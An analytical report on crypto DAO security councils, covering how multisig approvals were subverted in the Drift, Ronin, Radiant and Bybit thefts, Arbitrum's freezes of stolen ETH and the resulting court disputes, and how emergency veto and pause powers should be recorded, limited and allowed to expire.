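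How the thieves obtained the approvals matters more to anyone designing a council. The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack* reports that Drift denied its code had a bug and blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". Signers may have misread what they approved, or thieves may have used the signers' devices to approve it without them. SecurityWeek cites an analysis by PIF Research Labs in which, five hours before the withdrawals, one signer proposed handing over the administrator key and a second approved the proposal within one second. Nobody can read a transaction in a second, so that approval was either automatic or prepared earlier. TRM Labs does not mention a five-hour gap.

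### What a delay would have changed

A timelock on administrative changes would have given Drift time to react. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) values customers' positions at prices from 16:06 UTC, before the attack began, and says that the exchange paused at 18:31:47. Drift therefore paused the exchange within two hours and 26 minutes of the attack's start. With a three-hour timelock, an equally fast response might have come before the thieves took control.

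That assumes someone would have noticed a pending change of administrator as quickly as Drift noticed the missing money. If PIF's account is right, the thieves held the administrator key for five hours and nobody reacted, so a three-hour delay would have achieved nothing. Crowell & Moring recommends a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours. On either account, even 24 hours would have left ample time to cancel the change, provided an alert reached somebody who could. At Drift, two of the three members whose approvals the thieves lacked could have cancelled it, if cancelling also took two signatures.

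Requiring a third signature would have made the theft harder, but it would not have created time to respond. Thieves had already obtained three signatures at both Radiant and Bybit.

Expiring approvals would probably have defeated the plan as the thieves carried it out, since they collected the signatures in advance. More than a year earlier, OtterSec (2025), a security company, had warned that durable nonce transactions can be saved and reused, which makes it very hard to protect signers who can't see what they are signing. But expiry wouldn't stop a thief who fools two signers in the same minute. Drift also had withdrawal limits, but the thieves removed them once they became administrators.

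A delay works whether thieves deceive the signers, infect their devices or steal their keys. But any proposal to shorten the delay must itself wait for the full existing delay. Otherwise thieves can remove the delay first, or a council can accidentally remove it for them.

The same theft provides a small piece of evidence that delays work. Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, held two of the thieves' transfers until late July. At the prices on Drift's list of stolen tokens, the transfers were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of the loss. Recovery has otherwise been slow. About $9.2 million had been frozen by the end of September, according to Solana Compass' *Drift Protocol*.

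### Ronin, Radiant and Bybit

The three earlier thefts had higher thresholds than Drift's, and each got past its threshold in a different way.

| Case | Loss | Signatures needed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | $625 million | 5 of 9 | Whether one company controlled several keys |
| Radiant, October 2024 | About $50 million | 3 of 11 | Reading the transaction on an uninfected device |
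| Bybit, February 2025 | Nearly $1.5 billion | 3 | Comparing the real instruction with the website's description |
| Drift, April 2026 | $280–296 million | 2 of 5 | A delay, with someone watching for pending changes |

Withdrawals from the Ronin bridge, which connected two blockchains, required signatures from five of nine keys. Sky Mavis, the company that built Ronin, held four of the keys. A fifth key holder had once allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody revoked that permission when the arrangement ended. Thieves who broke into this one company could therefore produce all five signatures.

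At Radiant, the thieves posed as a known contact and sent a file containing malicious software. The signers' computers then displayed normal transactions while their hardware wallets, the small devices that store keys, signed different ones. Radiant's council paused the service within two hours, but the thieves still have the stolen keys after a pause. If those keys can lift the pause, the council has to replace the affected signers before the service is safe. A DAO should therefore practise and time both pausing the service and replacing signers.

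Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts. The website they all used showed them a false description of the instruction, which actually gave thieves control of the account. index.vn's *North Korea linked group carried out a six month operation* quotes Michael Pearl of the security company Cyvers, who sees the same pattern at Bybit and Drift and argues that the number of signers wasn't the core problem. He is right about Bybit, because a fourth signer would have relied on the same website.

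Ronin's and Bybit's multisigs held money, while Radiant's and Drift's governed protocols. False displays helped thieves against one of each kind, Bybit's and Radiant's, so the type of failure did not match the multisig's purpose.

### A signing procedure

These cases suggest a routine for any council, including one that only cancels proposals.

1. Read the action on a device used for nothing but signing, and decode it with software other than the website that asked for the signature. For a veto, check that the instruction goes to the veto contract, that it cancels, and that the proposal's fingerprint matches the one in the voting contract. Nothing else should be in the transaction.
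2. Confirm the request through a second channel. Call another council member on a number saved beforehand and ask what they are signing and why. Don't rely on the contact details in the request, or on having met the person who sent it.
3. Give every approval a deadline. If the action hasn't run by then, cancel the approval and start again.
4. Put a delay on any change that widens or transfers the council's power, such as new members, a lower threshold or a code upgrade. Vetoes and pauses should still take effect at once.
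5. Replace keys on a schedule, and immediately if a device is lost or behaves oddly. Then look for permissions that the old key or a former member still has, since one of these gave Ronin's thieves their fifth signature.
6. Rehearse all of this, including with requests that signers ought to refuse.

The first check is easier for a cancel-only council than for any other, because a genuine veto always has the same form except for the fingerprint. An upgrade can contain thousands of lines of code, so a signer may have to trust somebody else's description of it.

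How to set a deadline depends on the blockchain. Solana's ordinary transactions expire automatically. Approvals in a Safe multisig on Ethereum don't expire, but each transaction has a sequence number, and only one transaction with a given number can run. A council can make an abandoned approval unusable by running an empty transaction with the same number.

Under a proposal described in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026), Solana's developers would abolish durable nonces, but not before May 5, 2027, and only once a replacement is available. Custodians who sign offline need a replacement because they often can't finish within 90 seconds. If it is another program that stores approvals, each organisation will have to make sure its own version can revoke them.

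Drift's relaunch plan included most of this routine: dedicated signing devices, checks outside the main signing website, timelocks with alerts, no durable nonces, new keys and quarterly security sessions. The exchange reopened as Velocity on September 29, 2026. Velocity says its main groups of key holders now act with a delay, and that a separate pause key can stop the exchange but can't restart it. Solana Compass could not confirm these controls on the blockchain. It also notes that none of the exchange's code audits covers the live settings or the administrator keys, where the old exchange failed. A DAO therefore has to check its settings and keys separately, even if its code audit is clean.

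#### What a suspicious signer should do

A signer who spots a false request should refuse to sign and warn the others. Suppose thieves approach the members of a 2-of-5 council one at a time, and each member has a 50% chance of noticing the trick. If members who notice only decline, the thieves can keep trying the rest and get two approvals 81% of the time. If the first member to notice warns everyone and all signing stops, the thieves succeed only when the first two members both miss the trick, which happens 25% of the time. When each member has an 80% chance of noticing, the thieves succeed 26% of the time without a warning and 4% with one.

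A rule about reporting can protect the veto more than much better training can, but it works only if people speak up. Someone who nearly fell for a trick, or who already signed, may be too embarrassed to say so. The council should treat false alarms as normal and never penalise them.

These checks fit easily within a two-day timelock, since five signers who each need 20 minutes can work at the same time. During an active theft, however, a 20-minute delay could be ruinous, as it would have been at Drift. It therefore makes sense to let one person trigger a pause immediately, as long as that person's key can do nothing else and others can lift a mistaken pause.

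### RARI DAO's test veto

RARI DAO planned a public rehearsal of its veto in May 2025. *Test proposal DAO v2* (janabe.eth, 2025) proposed a transfer of 0.001 ETH, worth a few dollars. Token holders would approve it like a normal proposal, and the security council would veto it during the timelock. The DAO would then confirm that nobody could execute the transfer, and publish a technical analysis and delegates' comments.

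This is a good design for testing the veto mechanism. The proposal was harmless if the veto failed, and it would pass through the same contracts as a real one. The test would show whether the council had the right permissions, whether enough members could still sign, and whether a cancelled proposal stayed cancelled, a question that had also come up at ENS.

It is less certain whether the test worked. Tally lists the proposal as cancelled but doesn't show who cancelled it, and the promised analysis isn't there. The council may have vetoed it as planned, or the proposer may have withdrawn it. A rehearsal should leave a record of who signed, how long each signature took and what went wrong, so that later councils can learn from it.

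RARI's plan also announced the drill in advance. The proposal's title identified it as a veto test, and the timetable set aside a week for voting and coordination with the council. An announced drill is the right place to start, because a surprise proposal could alarm token holders. But it doesn't test whether council members would notice a problem or could be reached on a Sunday. For a second drill, RARI could announce the month but not the day.

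Neither drill would have exposed the weakness at Drift, where signers approved something they should have refused. To test for that weakness, the organiser could ask members to sign a "veto" whose fingerprint belongs to a different, harmless test proposal. Anyone who signs has skipped the first check. The organiser should run this drill on a test network so that it doesn't produce real signatures that somebody could use.

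### When a thief controls a cancel-only veto

A thief who gets enough keys to a cancel-only veto like ENS's can't use them to take the treasury, because the contract accepts only instructions to cancel. Tricking the council's signers into cancelling a sound proposal also gains an attacker little, because supporters can resubmit it.

Full control of the keys is worse, because a thief can then cancel every proposal for as long as the veto power lasts. Flooding the thief with proposals does not help, because someone who wants to block everything does not need to assess each proposal and can have a program cancel them as they arrive.

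A thief could also profit indirectly from obstruction, by betting against the DAO's token and then canceling a proposal that investors were counting on, or by blocking the repair of a bug while exploiting it. A thief with enough votes could instead pass a malicious proposal, knowing that nobody would veto it. The thief would first have to lock out the honest members, because they could still cancel the proposal if their keys had only been copied.

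This is why even a cancel-only council should delay changes to its own membership. Without a delay, whoever first collects the required signatures can replace everyone else's keys, and a thief who planned the attack will probably be quicker. To prepare for emergencies, members can draft an instruction to replace keys, leave it unsigned, and practise signing it. Signing it in advance and storing it would create the kind of lasting approval that Drift's thieves exploited.

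With a delay, neither side can remove the other immediately, and each may be able to cancel the other's attempt. To settle the dispute, the DAO then needs a process that the council can't block. It could exempt from the veto any proposal that only replaces the veto holders.

A vote buyer could also use the exemption to install a friendly council and then take the treasury. The exempt proposal should therefore have a much longer timelock than others. If an ordinary vote takes nine days including a two-day timelock, as at ENS, two votes in a row take 18 days. Extending the first timelock to 30 days brings the total to 46. The old council can still veto an attempt on the treasury for the first 37 days, and other token holders have a month to gather votes against the second proposal or sell their tokens. The drawback is that a thief who steals the veto can also obstruct the DAO for at least 37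 days.

Most DAOs could survive the theft of their veto if their routine payments don't depend on new votes. A DAO can approve a capped budget for salaries and contractors in advance, so that payments continue while a thief holds the veto. Urgent repairs are harder because they need someone outside the council who can pause the faulty part with keys the thief doesn't have.

If the DAO has no exempt route, it has to negotiate with the thief, move to new contracts, or wait until the veto expires.

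## Using emergency power and answering for it

Honest council members can also get into trouble for using their keys. Twice in 2026, Arbitrum's security council took stolen cryptocurrency out of a thief's address and held it until token holders could vote on where it should go. The first time, people with an unrelated claim against the suspected thief tried to claim the money before the DAO could release it.

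### How the council moved money without the thief's key

On April 18, 2026, thieves robbed KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by Ethereum's currency, ETH. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) puts the theft at $292 million. About a quarter of that value, 30,766 ETH, ended up at one address on Arbitrum.

Normally, only someone with an address's private key can send money from it. But Arbitrum also accepts instructions from Ethereum, which arrive through a contract called the Inbox, and the Inbox tells Arbitrum which address sent each one. The council can replace this contract immediately if nine of its 12 members sign. Its report on Arbitrum's forum, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes three steps:

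1. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that let it name any address as the sender.
2. It sent an instruction in the name of the thief's address, transferring the ETH to a holding address that ends in 0DA0.
3. It put the original Inbox back.

All three steps ran as a single transaction, so nobody else could use the altered Inbox in between. The council moved the ETH by changing the code, although this is commonly called a freeze. The power to change code may be the widest a council can hold.

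According to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026), the council said it acted with input from law enforcement about the exploiter's identity and considered its duty to protect the community's security and integrity. The council left the release of the money to a vote.

That was sensible, because only the first decision was urgent. The thief could have moved the ETH within minutes, while deciding which victims to pay could wait for a debate. It also kept nine people from choosing who got $71 million. But the vote is only a commitment, because nine members who can send money from a thief's address can presumably send it from the holding address in the same way.

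### The case for acting, and the missing rules

The best argument for the freeze is that a vote would have been far too slow. Goverland (2026) lists the steps for releasing the ETH, which apply to any constitutional proposal at Arbitrum and take at least 49 days: two weeks of discussion and preliminary voting, a three-day wait before the binding vote opens, 14 days of voting, and at least 18 days of delays before the proposal takes effect.

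Robby Greenfield, who replied to the council's report, compared Arbitrum with the lending service Aave, whose voters couldn't adjust its risk settings quickly enough during the same incident. Greenfield estimated that this left about $8 billion exposed to a chain of forced sales.

Greenfield supported the freeze but objected that the power behind it had too few limits. The council had shown that it could impersonate any address, and nothing stopped it from adding the same function again for another purpose. Another commenter, who also agreed with the action, complained that the council had never published the conditions for bypassing a vote or said who could ask it to do so. A third commenter called the council's authority narrow because it had only frozen the funds and left the rest to the DAO.

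The third commenter confused how the council used its power with how far that power extends. The council acted narrowly, but it can make any change to the code. Arbitrum's constitution reserves immediate action for security emergencies, which gives some guidance but doesn't settle this case, because the thieves didn't exploit a fault in Arbitrum's own code. If a theft from another project counts as an emergency, token holders need to know how large or how certain the theft must be. They might also ask whether the council would do the same for a little-known victim.

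### Creditors claim the ETH

On April 25, Aave Labs, which develops Aave, and several other companies proposed using the ETH to restore rsETH's backing. The ETH would go to a 3-of-4 multisig with signers from four companies. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Backs $71M Kelp ETH Release* reports that about 91% of the preliminary vote was in favour and less than 1% against, with nearly all the rest abstaining.

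While that vote was running, lawyers for three groups of people with American court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO". Charles Gerstein (2026), one of the lawyers, posted it in the forum thread about the release. The judgments were for $330 million, $169.4 million and $378 million, a total of about $877 million before interest. The frozen ETH would have covered about 8% of that total.

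The creditors argued that North Korean hackers had taken the ETH, so North Korea had an interest in it, and that the DAO now held it. Before the freeze, a court order would have achieved nothing because only the thief controlled the ETH. Once the council rescued it, the creditors had a party they could serve with legal papers.

Under the New York rule that Gerstein quoted, the notice takes effect if the creditor states, without having to prove it first, that the debtor has an interest in specified property that the recipient holds. The recipient then can't transfer the property for up to a year without a court's permission, and disobedience is contempt of court. If the property turns out to belong to somebody else, the creditor must pay for any damage the restraint causes.

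A delegate in the forum thread *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* answered that a thief gains no title to stolen property, so the ETH still belonged to the depositors. Taking it for North Korea's creditors would make one group of victims pay another. Aave's American company, Aave LLC, made the same point about title when it asked the court to cancel the notice. The argument is strong on who should end up with the money, but it couldn't release the ETH by itself, because the notice stayed in effect until a judge changed it.

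The court moved quickly. Lawyers served the notice on the evening of Friday, May 1. Aave LLC filed its emergency motion on Monday, the judge heard it on Wednesday, and an order followed on Friday, May 8. *Amended Release of Frozen ETH Pursuant to Court Order* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues, 2026), the revised proposal, sets out its terms:

- The DAO could vote to transfer the ETH to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC.
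- The restraint would follow the ETH, so Aave LLC couldn't sell it, lend it or pay it to victims without the court's permission.
- Nobody would breach the notice by starting the transaction, voting on it or taking part in the transfer.
- The judge reserved every other question, including whether and when the victims could have the money.

This let the DAO hand over the ETH while preserving the creditors' claim. But voters were now approving something that was not exactly what they had supported in the preliminary vote. The multisig shared by four companies had been replaced by a wallet that one of them controlled, and that company's own users stood to benefit from the recovery.

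L2BEAT voted for the amended version and said that the court had not compelled the DAO to take this course. The order permitted a transfer but did not require one, and voting the proposal down would have left the ETH where it was. But according to the proposal, the order forced the change of recipient.

One delegate compared the instruction with the proposal and found that the transaction would move 0.05 ETH less than promised. A developer explained that the difference, about $100 in a $65 million transfer, would cover the transaction fee, which had to come out of the frozen account. The delegate worried that a court might not accept the explanation, so even the fee should be documented when people move disputed property.

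### Who has to obey an order to a DAO

The creditors treated the DAO as a legal person that could hold property and be in contempt of court. A DAO has no physical address where a notice can be delivered, so Gerstein delivered it through the forum. In the proposal's account of the May hearing, the DAO also had no lawyer of its own. Aave LLC argued for releasing the ETH, and its interests happened to match those of most voters. If a future claimant's interests differ from the DAO's, the DAO will need someone else to represent it.

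The order changed the DAO's obligations but left the remaining objections to the notice unresolved. A court can therefore affect what a DAO does before anyone settles what kind of legal entity it is.

Delegates wanted to know whether they could be personally liable for voting. The original proposal offered to cover legal costs and damages for the Arbitrum Foundation, the council and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software. Several delegates asked why this indemnity didn't include them. One wasn't sure that Arbitrum's own insurance would protect delegates if the insurer denied a claim or the money ran out. Another voter abstained because of the legal risk, despite wanting to help the recovery.

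The May 8 order removed much of this worry, and the Arbitrum Foundation quoted the order's protection when it told delegates that the process should continue. But the protection covers only breaches of that one notice, so a different claimant could still sue over the same transfer. It also didn't apply retroactively to the council members who had signed the freeze in April.

### The Binance freeze

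Arbitrum's council used the same method after the theft from Binance on October 29. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council moved 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, to the same holding address. At the prices Basis Desk gives, the ETH was worth about $19 million and the ARB about $12 million.

The forced transfers also used up the next sequence numbers for the thief's address, which invalidated any transactions the thief might have signed with those numbers in advance as a precaution.

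Because people vote with ARB, freezing it also meant that a thief could not use those tokens to try to sway the vote on the frozen money. The 74.6 million tokens are almost half of the 150 million votes that a constitutional proposal needed for a quorum.

On November 5, Binance proposed that the DAO return everything to it. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes terms that dealt with most of the problems from the spring. Three Binance companies would jointly indemnify the foundation, Offchain Labs and the council's members, with no upper limit, and sign the agreements before the binding vote. If a court restrained the transfer, the process would pause. The indemnity again left out the delegates.

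Binance also went to court itself, and on November 18 it announced an injunction from the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) reports that the injunction ordered 18 companies, including the stablecoin issuer Circle, to keep the stolen assets frozen and not to lend them, swap them or mix them with their own. Many of the firms holding assets had asked for a court order before they would return anything. The judges set a hearing for December 1 on whether to keep the injunction in place.

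A wider order against the unidentified thieves covers $6.5 billion. According to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, Binance can serve the order on the blockchain and can add to its list of 26,000 linked addresses.

CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million ARB had backed the release by December 2 and that voting was due to close on December 4. If the proposal passes, at least 18 days of delays would follow, so Binance could not receive the assets before about December 22.

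The creditors' notice from the spring also covered any North Korean property the DAO later received, and such notices can last a year. DL News links the Binance theft to a North Korean group. If the notice still binds the DAO, the creditors could argue that it covers the second batch, and Binance would have to answer the same argument about title that Aave LLC did. The clause that pauses the transfer therefore serves a practical purpose.

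### Did the first freeze make the second easier?

In practical terms it almost certainly did.

| | KelpDAO freeze | Binance freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Time from theft to freeze | Two to three days | About a day or less |
| Method | New code that impersonates the sender | The same method |
| First release proposal | 5 days after the freeze | 7 days after the freeze |
| Response to a court restraint | Voters changed the plan after the notice | Proposal included a pause from the start |
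| Indemnity for council members | Offered in the release proposal | Offered in the release proposal, with no cap |

The first row is the weakest evidence. The council may have acted faster in October because the Binance theft was far larger and others were already looking for the money. Binance says companies and others across the industry froze more than $3 billion, so Arbitrum's council was also one of many taking action, whereas in April it had to decide alone whether a rollup should freeze funds at all.

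It is harder to tell whether the members also needed less persuading the second time. Both cases involved a large theft that hardly anyone disputed, so they don't test whether the council has become readier to act on weak evidence. A request to freeze money in a contract dispute would be a better test, as would a police request about someone who hadn't been convicted of anything. The council's two successes will make such requests more likely, and anyone it turns down can ask why Binance deserved help and they didn't.

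In May, one delegate who voted to release the KelpDAO ETH asked for a standing policy on frozen assets before the next theft. The argument was still unsettled in November, when *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raised questions about the council's control over upgrades.

### Grounds written before the emergency

A policy on freezes should answer the questions that people asked after April. One version might look like this.

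| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What justifies a freeze? | A theft confirmed by the victim and by an investigator who doesn't work for the victim |
| Who can ask for one? | Anyone, but the council later publishes who asked |
| Which funds can it touch? | Funds traced to the theft, in addresses that no other users share |
| Where can it send them? | Only to a holding address, never to a claimant |
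| When must voters get a say? | Within 30 days |

The two freezes would probably have met these rules, so the rules matter mostly for what they exclude. They would have stopped a council from intervening in the goldCOMP transfer at Compound, which voters had approved. They would also have stopped a council from acting against the trader who bet against JELLY on Hyperliquid, since a trade that hurts an exchange isn't necessarily theft. If people want a council to have some power over cases like these, they should grant it openly instead of letting the council broaden the meaning of "theft".

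Publishing the rules lets thieves plan around them. If a council said that it ignored thefts under $10 million, thieves could take $9 million at a time. The list above therefore sets no minimum, although the council will get more requests as a result. A policy that says the council "must" act in certain cases could also invite lawsuits from victims it failed to help. Saying that the council "may" act is safer, provided it explains its refusals.

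A veto needs the same kind of rules as a freeze, but with different grounds for using it. According to critics of Arbitrum's council, ENS's conditions for cancelling a proposal are more precise than anything the council had published about freezes by April. A DAO that gives one group both powers needs a separate list of grounds for each, because evidence of theft is little help in judging whether a vote was corrupt.

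### Recording the vote

In an emergency the council may stop collecting signatures once it has nine, so the blockchain doesn't show whether a member who didn't sign supported the plan or opposed it. Each member should therefore record one of four answers: yes, no, unavailable, or conflicted. A member who votes no should add a sentence or two of reasons.

Written dissent is useful even when the majority is right. If two members of Arbitrum's council had written in April that creditors might claim the ETH, the DAO could have hired a lawyer during the 11 days before the notice arrived. A written objection also helps voters tell a careful council from one whose members sign whatever the developers send.

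Requiring every member with a conflict of interest to stand aside could leave a council unable to act. If three of Arbitrum's 12 members can't sign, all nine of the others have to. If each has an 80% chance of being available, as in the earlier examples, all nine will be available only 13% of the time. In a small industry, a theft from a large exchange could easily affect three members who hold money there. It may be better to let members with minor conflicts sign and disclose the conflict, and to appoint substitutes for those with serious ones.

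The council also has to keep a record of its discussions. In May, Arbitrum's council members learned of a software flaw through Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Signal is a sensible way to reach people quickly, but somebody should copy the decision and the evidence into a lasting record the same day.

### Reporting within days

The report on the May flaw, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), is better than the one on the April freeze. Anyone could have sent a message that stripped Arbitrum's bridge of its permission to pass constitutional proposals to Ethereum. The release of the KelpDAO ETH depended on such a proposal. The attack message would have had to wait seven days, so the council would have had time to block it and could have restored the permission afterwards.

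| In the council's report | April freeze | May flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the council did, with the transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Who raised the alarm | No | The Arbitrum Foundation |
| Timeline from warning to action | No | Yes |
| What would have happened without action | No | Yes |
| Why it skipped an outside audit | No | Yes |
| How each member voted | No | No |

The timeline shows that the council took about 66 hours to go from the first warning to a finished fix, and spent only the last 40 minutes collecting signatures. Someone who wants the council to act faster can therefore look at the time spent on review and preparation. One reply to the April report asked for a similar timeline of the KelpDAO freeze, to judge whether the council or its monitoring had been too slow.

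Even the one time given in the April report seems to be wrong. The council dated the freeze to 11:26 p.m. in New York on April 21, but The Block had published the news 23 hours earlier, so the freeze must have happened on April 20. The council reported the May fix in British time, and the press reported the October freeze in Hong Kong time. A small dating error could matter in a court case about who held the money when. Using UTC, the standard time that doesn't change with place or season, would avoid most of the confusion.

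A council could publish a short notice within a day and the full report within a week. It may sometimes need to withhold details, for example when other projects share a flaw and haven't fixed it yet. In that case the notice should give a date for publishing them.

Council members should also expect lawyers to read their report. The council told the public that law enforcement had helped identify the exploiter, and a creditor looking for North Korean assets would find that statement useful. Leaving it out would have hidden one of the main reasons for acting. A lawyer can help phrase such statements, but the members shouldn't let legal caution reduce the report to a list of transactions.

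### What the wider body should vote on

Neither release vote was about whether the council had been right to act. A token holder who thought the freeze was an abuse of power could still vote to give the ETH back to its owners, since leaving it frozen helped nobody. The 91% in the April preliminary vote is therefore stronger evidence of support for the victims than for the council.

The DAO should decide separately whether the council acted within its published grounds. If it finds that the council did not, it could tighten the grounds, start removing members, or order a review, but it couldn't sensibly send the money back to the thief. If the council vetoed a proposal, the DAO could hold a fresh vote on it, unless a vote buyer still holds a majority.

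Voters also need to know what happens if too few of them vote. Two days before voting was scheduled to close, Binance's proposal had cleared the quorum by only about 7%. Had it fallen short, the assets would have stayed at the holding address until somebody tried again. A large exchange that has already covered its customers' losses can tolerate that delay, but a small business whose working capital is frozen by mistake could fail. If ownership is disputed, a DAO might let a court or an arbitrator decide after a failed vote.

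Delay costs money even when everyone agrees. ETH fell 30%, from $2,254 when Basis Desk reported the second freeze to about $1,580 when CoinLab reported on the vote a month later. That is a loss for someone who needs dollars, though not for someone owed a fixed number of ETH. After the KelpDAO theft, affected borrowers at Aave also kept paying interest while they waited. Borrowing $71 million for 49 days at 5% a year would cost nearly $480,000. A delegate suggested borrowing replacement ETH and repaying it from the frozen funds, and the recovery group later planned to borrow some as a contingency. Such a loan turns the cost of a slow vote into a known interest bill, which the DAO can weigh against the benefit of a proper debate.

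### Legal cover before anyone signs

Members who fear a lawsuit may refuse to sign, and at Arbitrum four refusals are enough to stop the council. Suppose a member who earns $60,000 a year faces a 2% chance of a $1 million legal bill. The expected cost is $20,000, a third of the year's pay, and the member gains nothing personally from rescuing other people's money.

Binance's indemnity is generous, but it came a week after the members had signed. Unless they already had other cover, they signed at their own risk and hoped that somebody would pay for it later. An indemnity from the party that receives the money also creates a bad incentive, because members who rely on such promises will be more willing to help a large exchange that can offer unlimited cover than a small project that can't.

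It makes more sense for the DAO to provide standing cover, through insurance or a fund set aside for the purpose. The agreement should say:

- whether it covers delegates and the developers who write the emergency code, as well as the signers
- whether it pays legal bills as they arrive or only at the end
- what happens when the money runs out
- which conduct it excludes, such as taking a bribe

A member who ignores a restraining notice can be held in contempt even if they are indemnified, and others can do no more than pay the legal fees. The DAO therefore needs a named person to receive legal papers and a lawyer who can appear for it within a day or two. It could also agree in advance on a custodian for disputed assets. The judge approved Aave LLC for this role within a week, but if two victims were in dispute, neither would want the other to hold the money.

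### When the council declines to act

A refusal usually leaves no trace on the blockchain, so outsiders can't tell whether the members considered a request and rejected it or never saw it. Elem and Talmon counted 471 incidents in which an emergency power could have helped but nobody intervened. Because refusals usually go unrecorded, we can't tell from their count how many of these were deliberate.

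For each request that it declines, a council should record:

- who asked, when, and what they wanted
- what the members knew at the time, including what they couldn't confirm
- which of the published grounds the request failed to meet
- how each member voted, or that too few responded
- what new evidence would change the decision

The fourth item distinguishes a decision to refuse from a lack of responses. If eight members of Arbitrum's council say yes and four don't respond, the council hasn't decided against the request, and the victim should know to keep trying. If this happens twice, the DAO has learned that its threshold is too high or its members are too hard to reach.

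Publishing a refusal immediately can do harm. A thief might learn that the money is safe to move, or the council might accuse someone of a theft that never happened. The council could instead post a digital fingerprint of the record on the same day and release the text a month or two later, with the names of innocent people removed. Anyone could then check the text against the fingerprint to confirm that the members hadn't rewritten their reasons once they knew the outcome. Because removing names changes the fingerprint, the council would need to post a separate one for each part of the record, so that the unchanged parts could still be checked.

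## Deciding when the power ends and what replaces it

A council's record of vetoes and refusals also helps a DAO decide whether it still needs the council. A DAO can set a fixed end date for the council's power, end it once stated conditions hold, require voters to renew it from time to time, or grant it permanently.

| How the power ends | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The pause on Balancer's older pools | The danger outlasts the power |
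| When conditions hold | Gitcoin's "temporary" multisig, which has no end date | Nobody ever declares that the conditions hold |
| Unless voters renew it | Compound's proposal guardian | Whoever has the most votes decides |
| Never | Arbitrum's security council | The council can veto a proposal to abolish it |

A power can also end the first time someone uses it. Lido pools users' ETH and stakes it, locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a panic button that lets one designated account immediately pause a set of contracts for a limited time. The button works only once and expires even if nobody presses it. Lido uses it because a DAO vote to pause them could take several days.

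Temporary powers often last longer than planned. Compound's voters have extended their guardian's role until 2030. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes a pause available only for the first three months, after which the exchange would become "unstoppable". Balancer gave later pools six months, and then four years. People may extend these powers partly because they fear blame. Anyone who ends a veto just before an attack will look foolish, while the harm from keeping an unnecessary one is hard to see. But sometimes the danger remains, so renewal alone isn't evidence of abuse.

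### Balancer's expired pause

Balancer is a crypto exchange where people trade against pools of tokens supplied by other users. *Payload PR*, a proposal from April 2024, argued that Balancer could have prevented all losses from a 2023 hack if it had been able to pause every affected pool. By then the six-month pause window on its version 5 stable pools had closed. The proposal introduced version 6 pools, which authorised callers could pause until February 2028.

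The proposal acknowledged that someone might coerce Balancer into pausing the pools and removing everyone else's right to restart them. But users could still withdraw their money during a pause, and any pause would end automatically within six months of the window closing.

On November 3, 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in the arithmetic of Balancer's pools. Early estimates put the theft at about $128 million, mainly affecting version 5 pools outside their pause window, according to SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist*. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the security company Hypernative detected the first abnormal trades at 7:46 UTC. Its controls had paused the version 6 pools about 20 minutes later.

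| | Version 5 pools | Version 6 pools |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2023 | February 2024 |
| Pause window | Closed around January 2024 | Open until February 2028 |
| Automatic pausing | No | Yes |
| Result | Took most of the losses | Avoided extensive losses |

Rekt lists the losses by blockchain and by pool, but not by version, so we can't tell from it exactly how much each group lost. Besides their pause windows, the groups differed in that the DAO had authorised Hypernative's automatic pause only for version 6, as Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* explains. If version 5 had still been pausable but people had needed to collect signatures first, the pause would probably have come later.

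Even a 20-minute response might have been too slow to save most of the money. Pools on Ethereum lost about $91.5 million, and Rekt lists only one main attack transaction and one withdrawal there. A pause would have helped more against copycats, the first of whom struck 53 minutes after the original attack. Rekt attributes about $17 million of the total to copycats and to losses on blockchains that had not published figures.

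A short pause window makes sense only if serious bugs are found early. The bug in Balancer's stable pools had been there since September 2021 and went unexploited for about four years.

Since nobody could pause the older pools, people intervened in other ways. Balancer and the security company Certora removed $4.1 million from vulnerable pools before thieves could take it, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko's *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. Sonic's freeze, Gnosis's restrictions on its bridge and StakeWise's reissued tokens were responses to the same attack. On Berachain, where an exchange had copied Balancer's code, validators halted the whole blockchain. People may therefore still intervene after the power to pause a pool has expired, and they may use much wider powers to do so.

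The more harm a power could do, the sooner it should expire. Four years is reasonable for a pause that leaves withdrawals open, because someone who misuses it can stop trading but can't take any money. A power to rewrite the code should come up for renewal much sooner.

### ENS reaches its end date

When ENS created its first council in 2024, alextnetto.eth wrote that the two-year limit on its veto would give the DAO time to get more tokens delegated. From July 24, 2026, anyone could permanently remove the council's power to cancel proposals by calling a function, but the power would remain until someone did.

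As the date approached, avsa.eth proposed renewing the council's term for another two years, arguing that the original danger remained because ENS still had a large treasury relative to its active voting power. The proposal also included a new contract that would make later renewals simpler. Only a DAO vote could extend the term, so the council couldn't prolong its own power.

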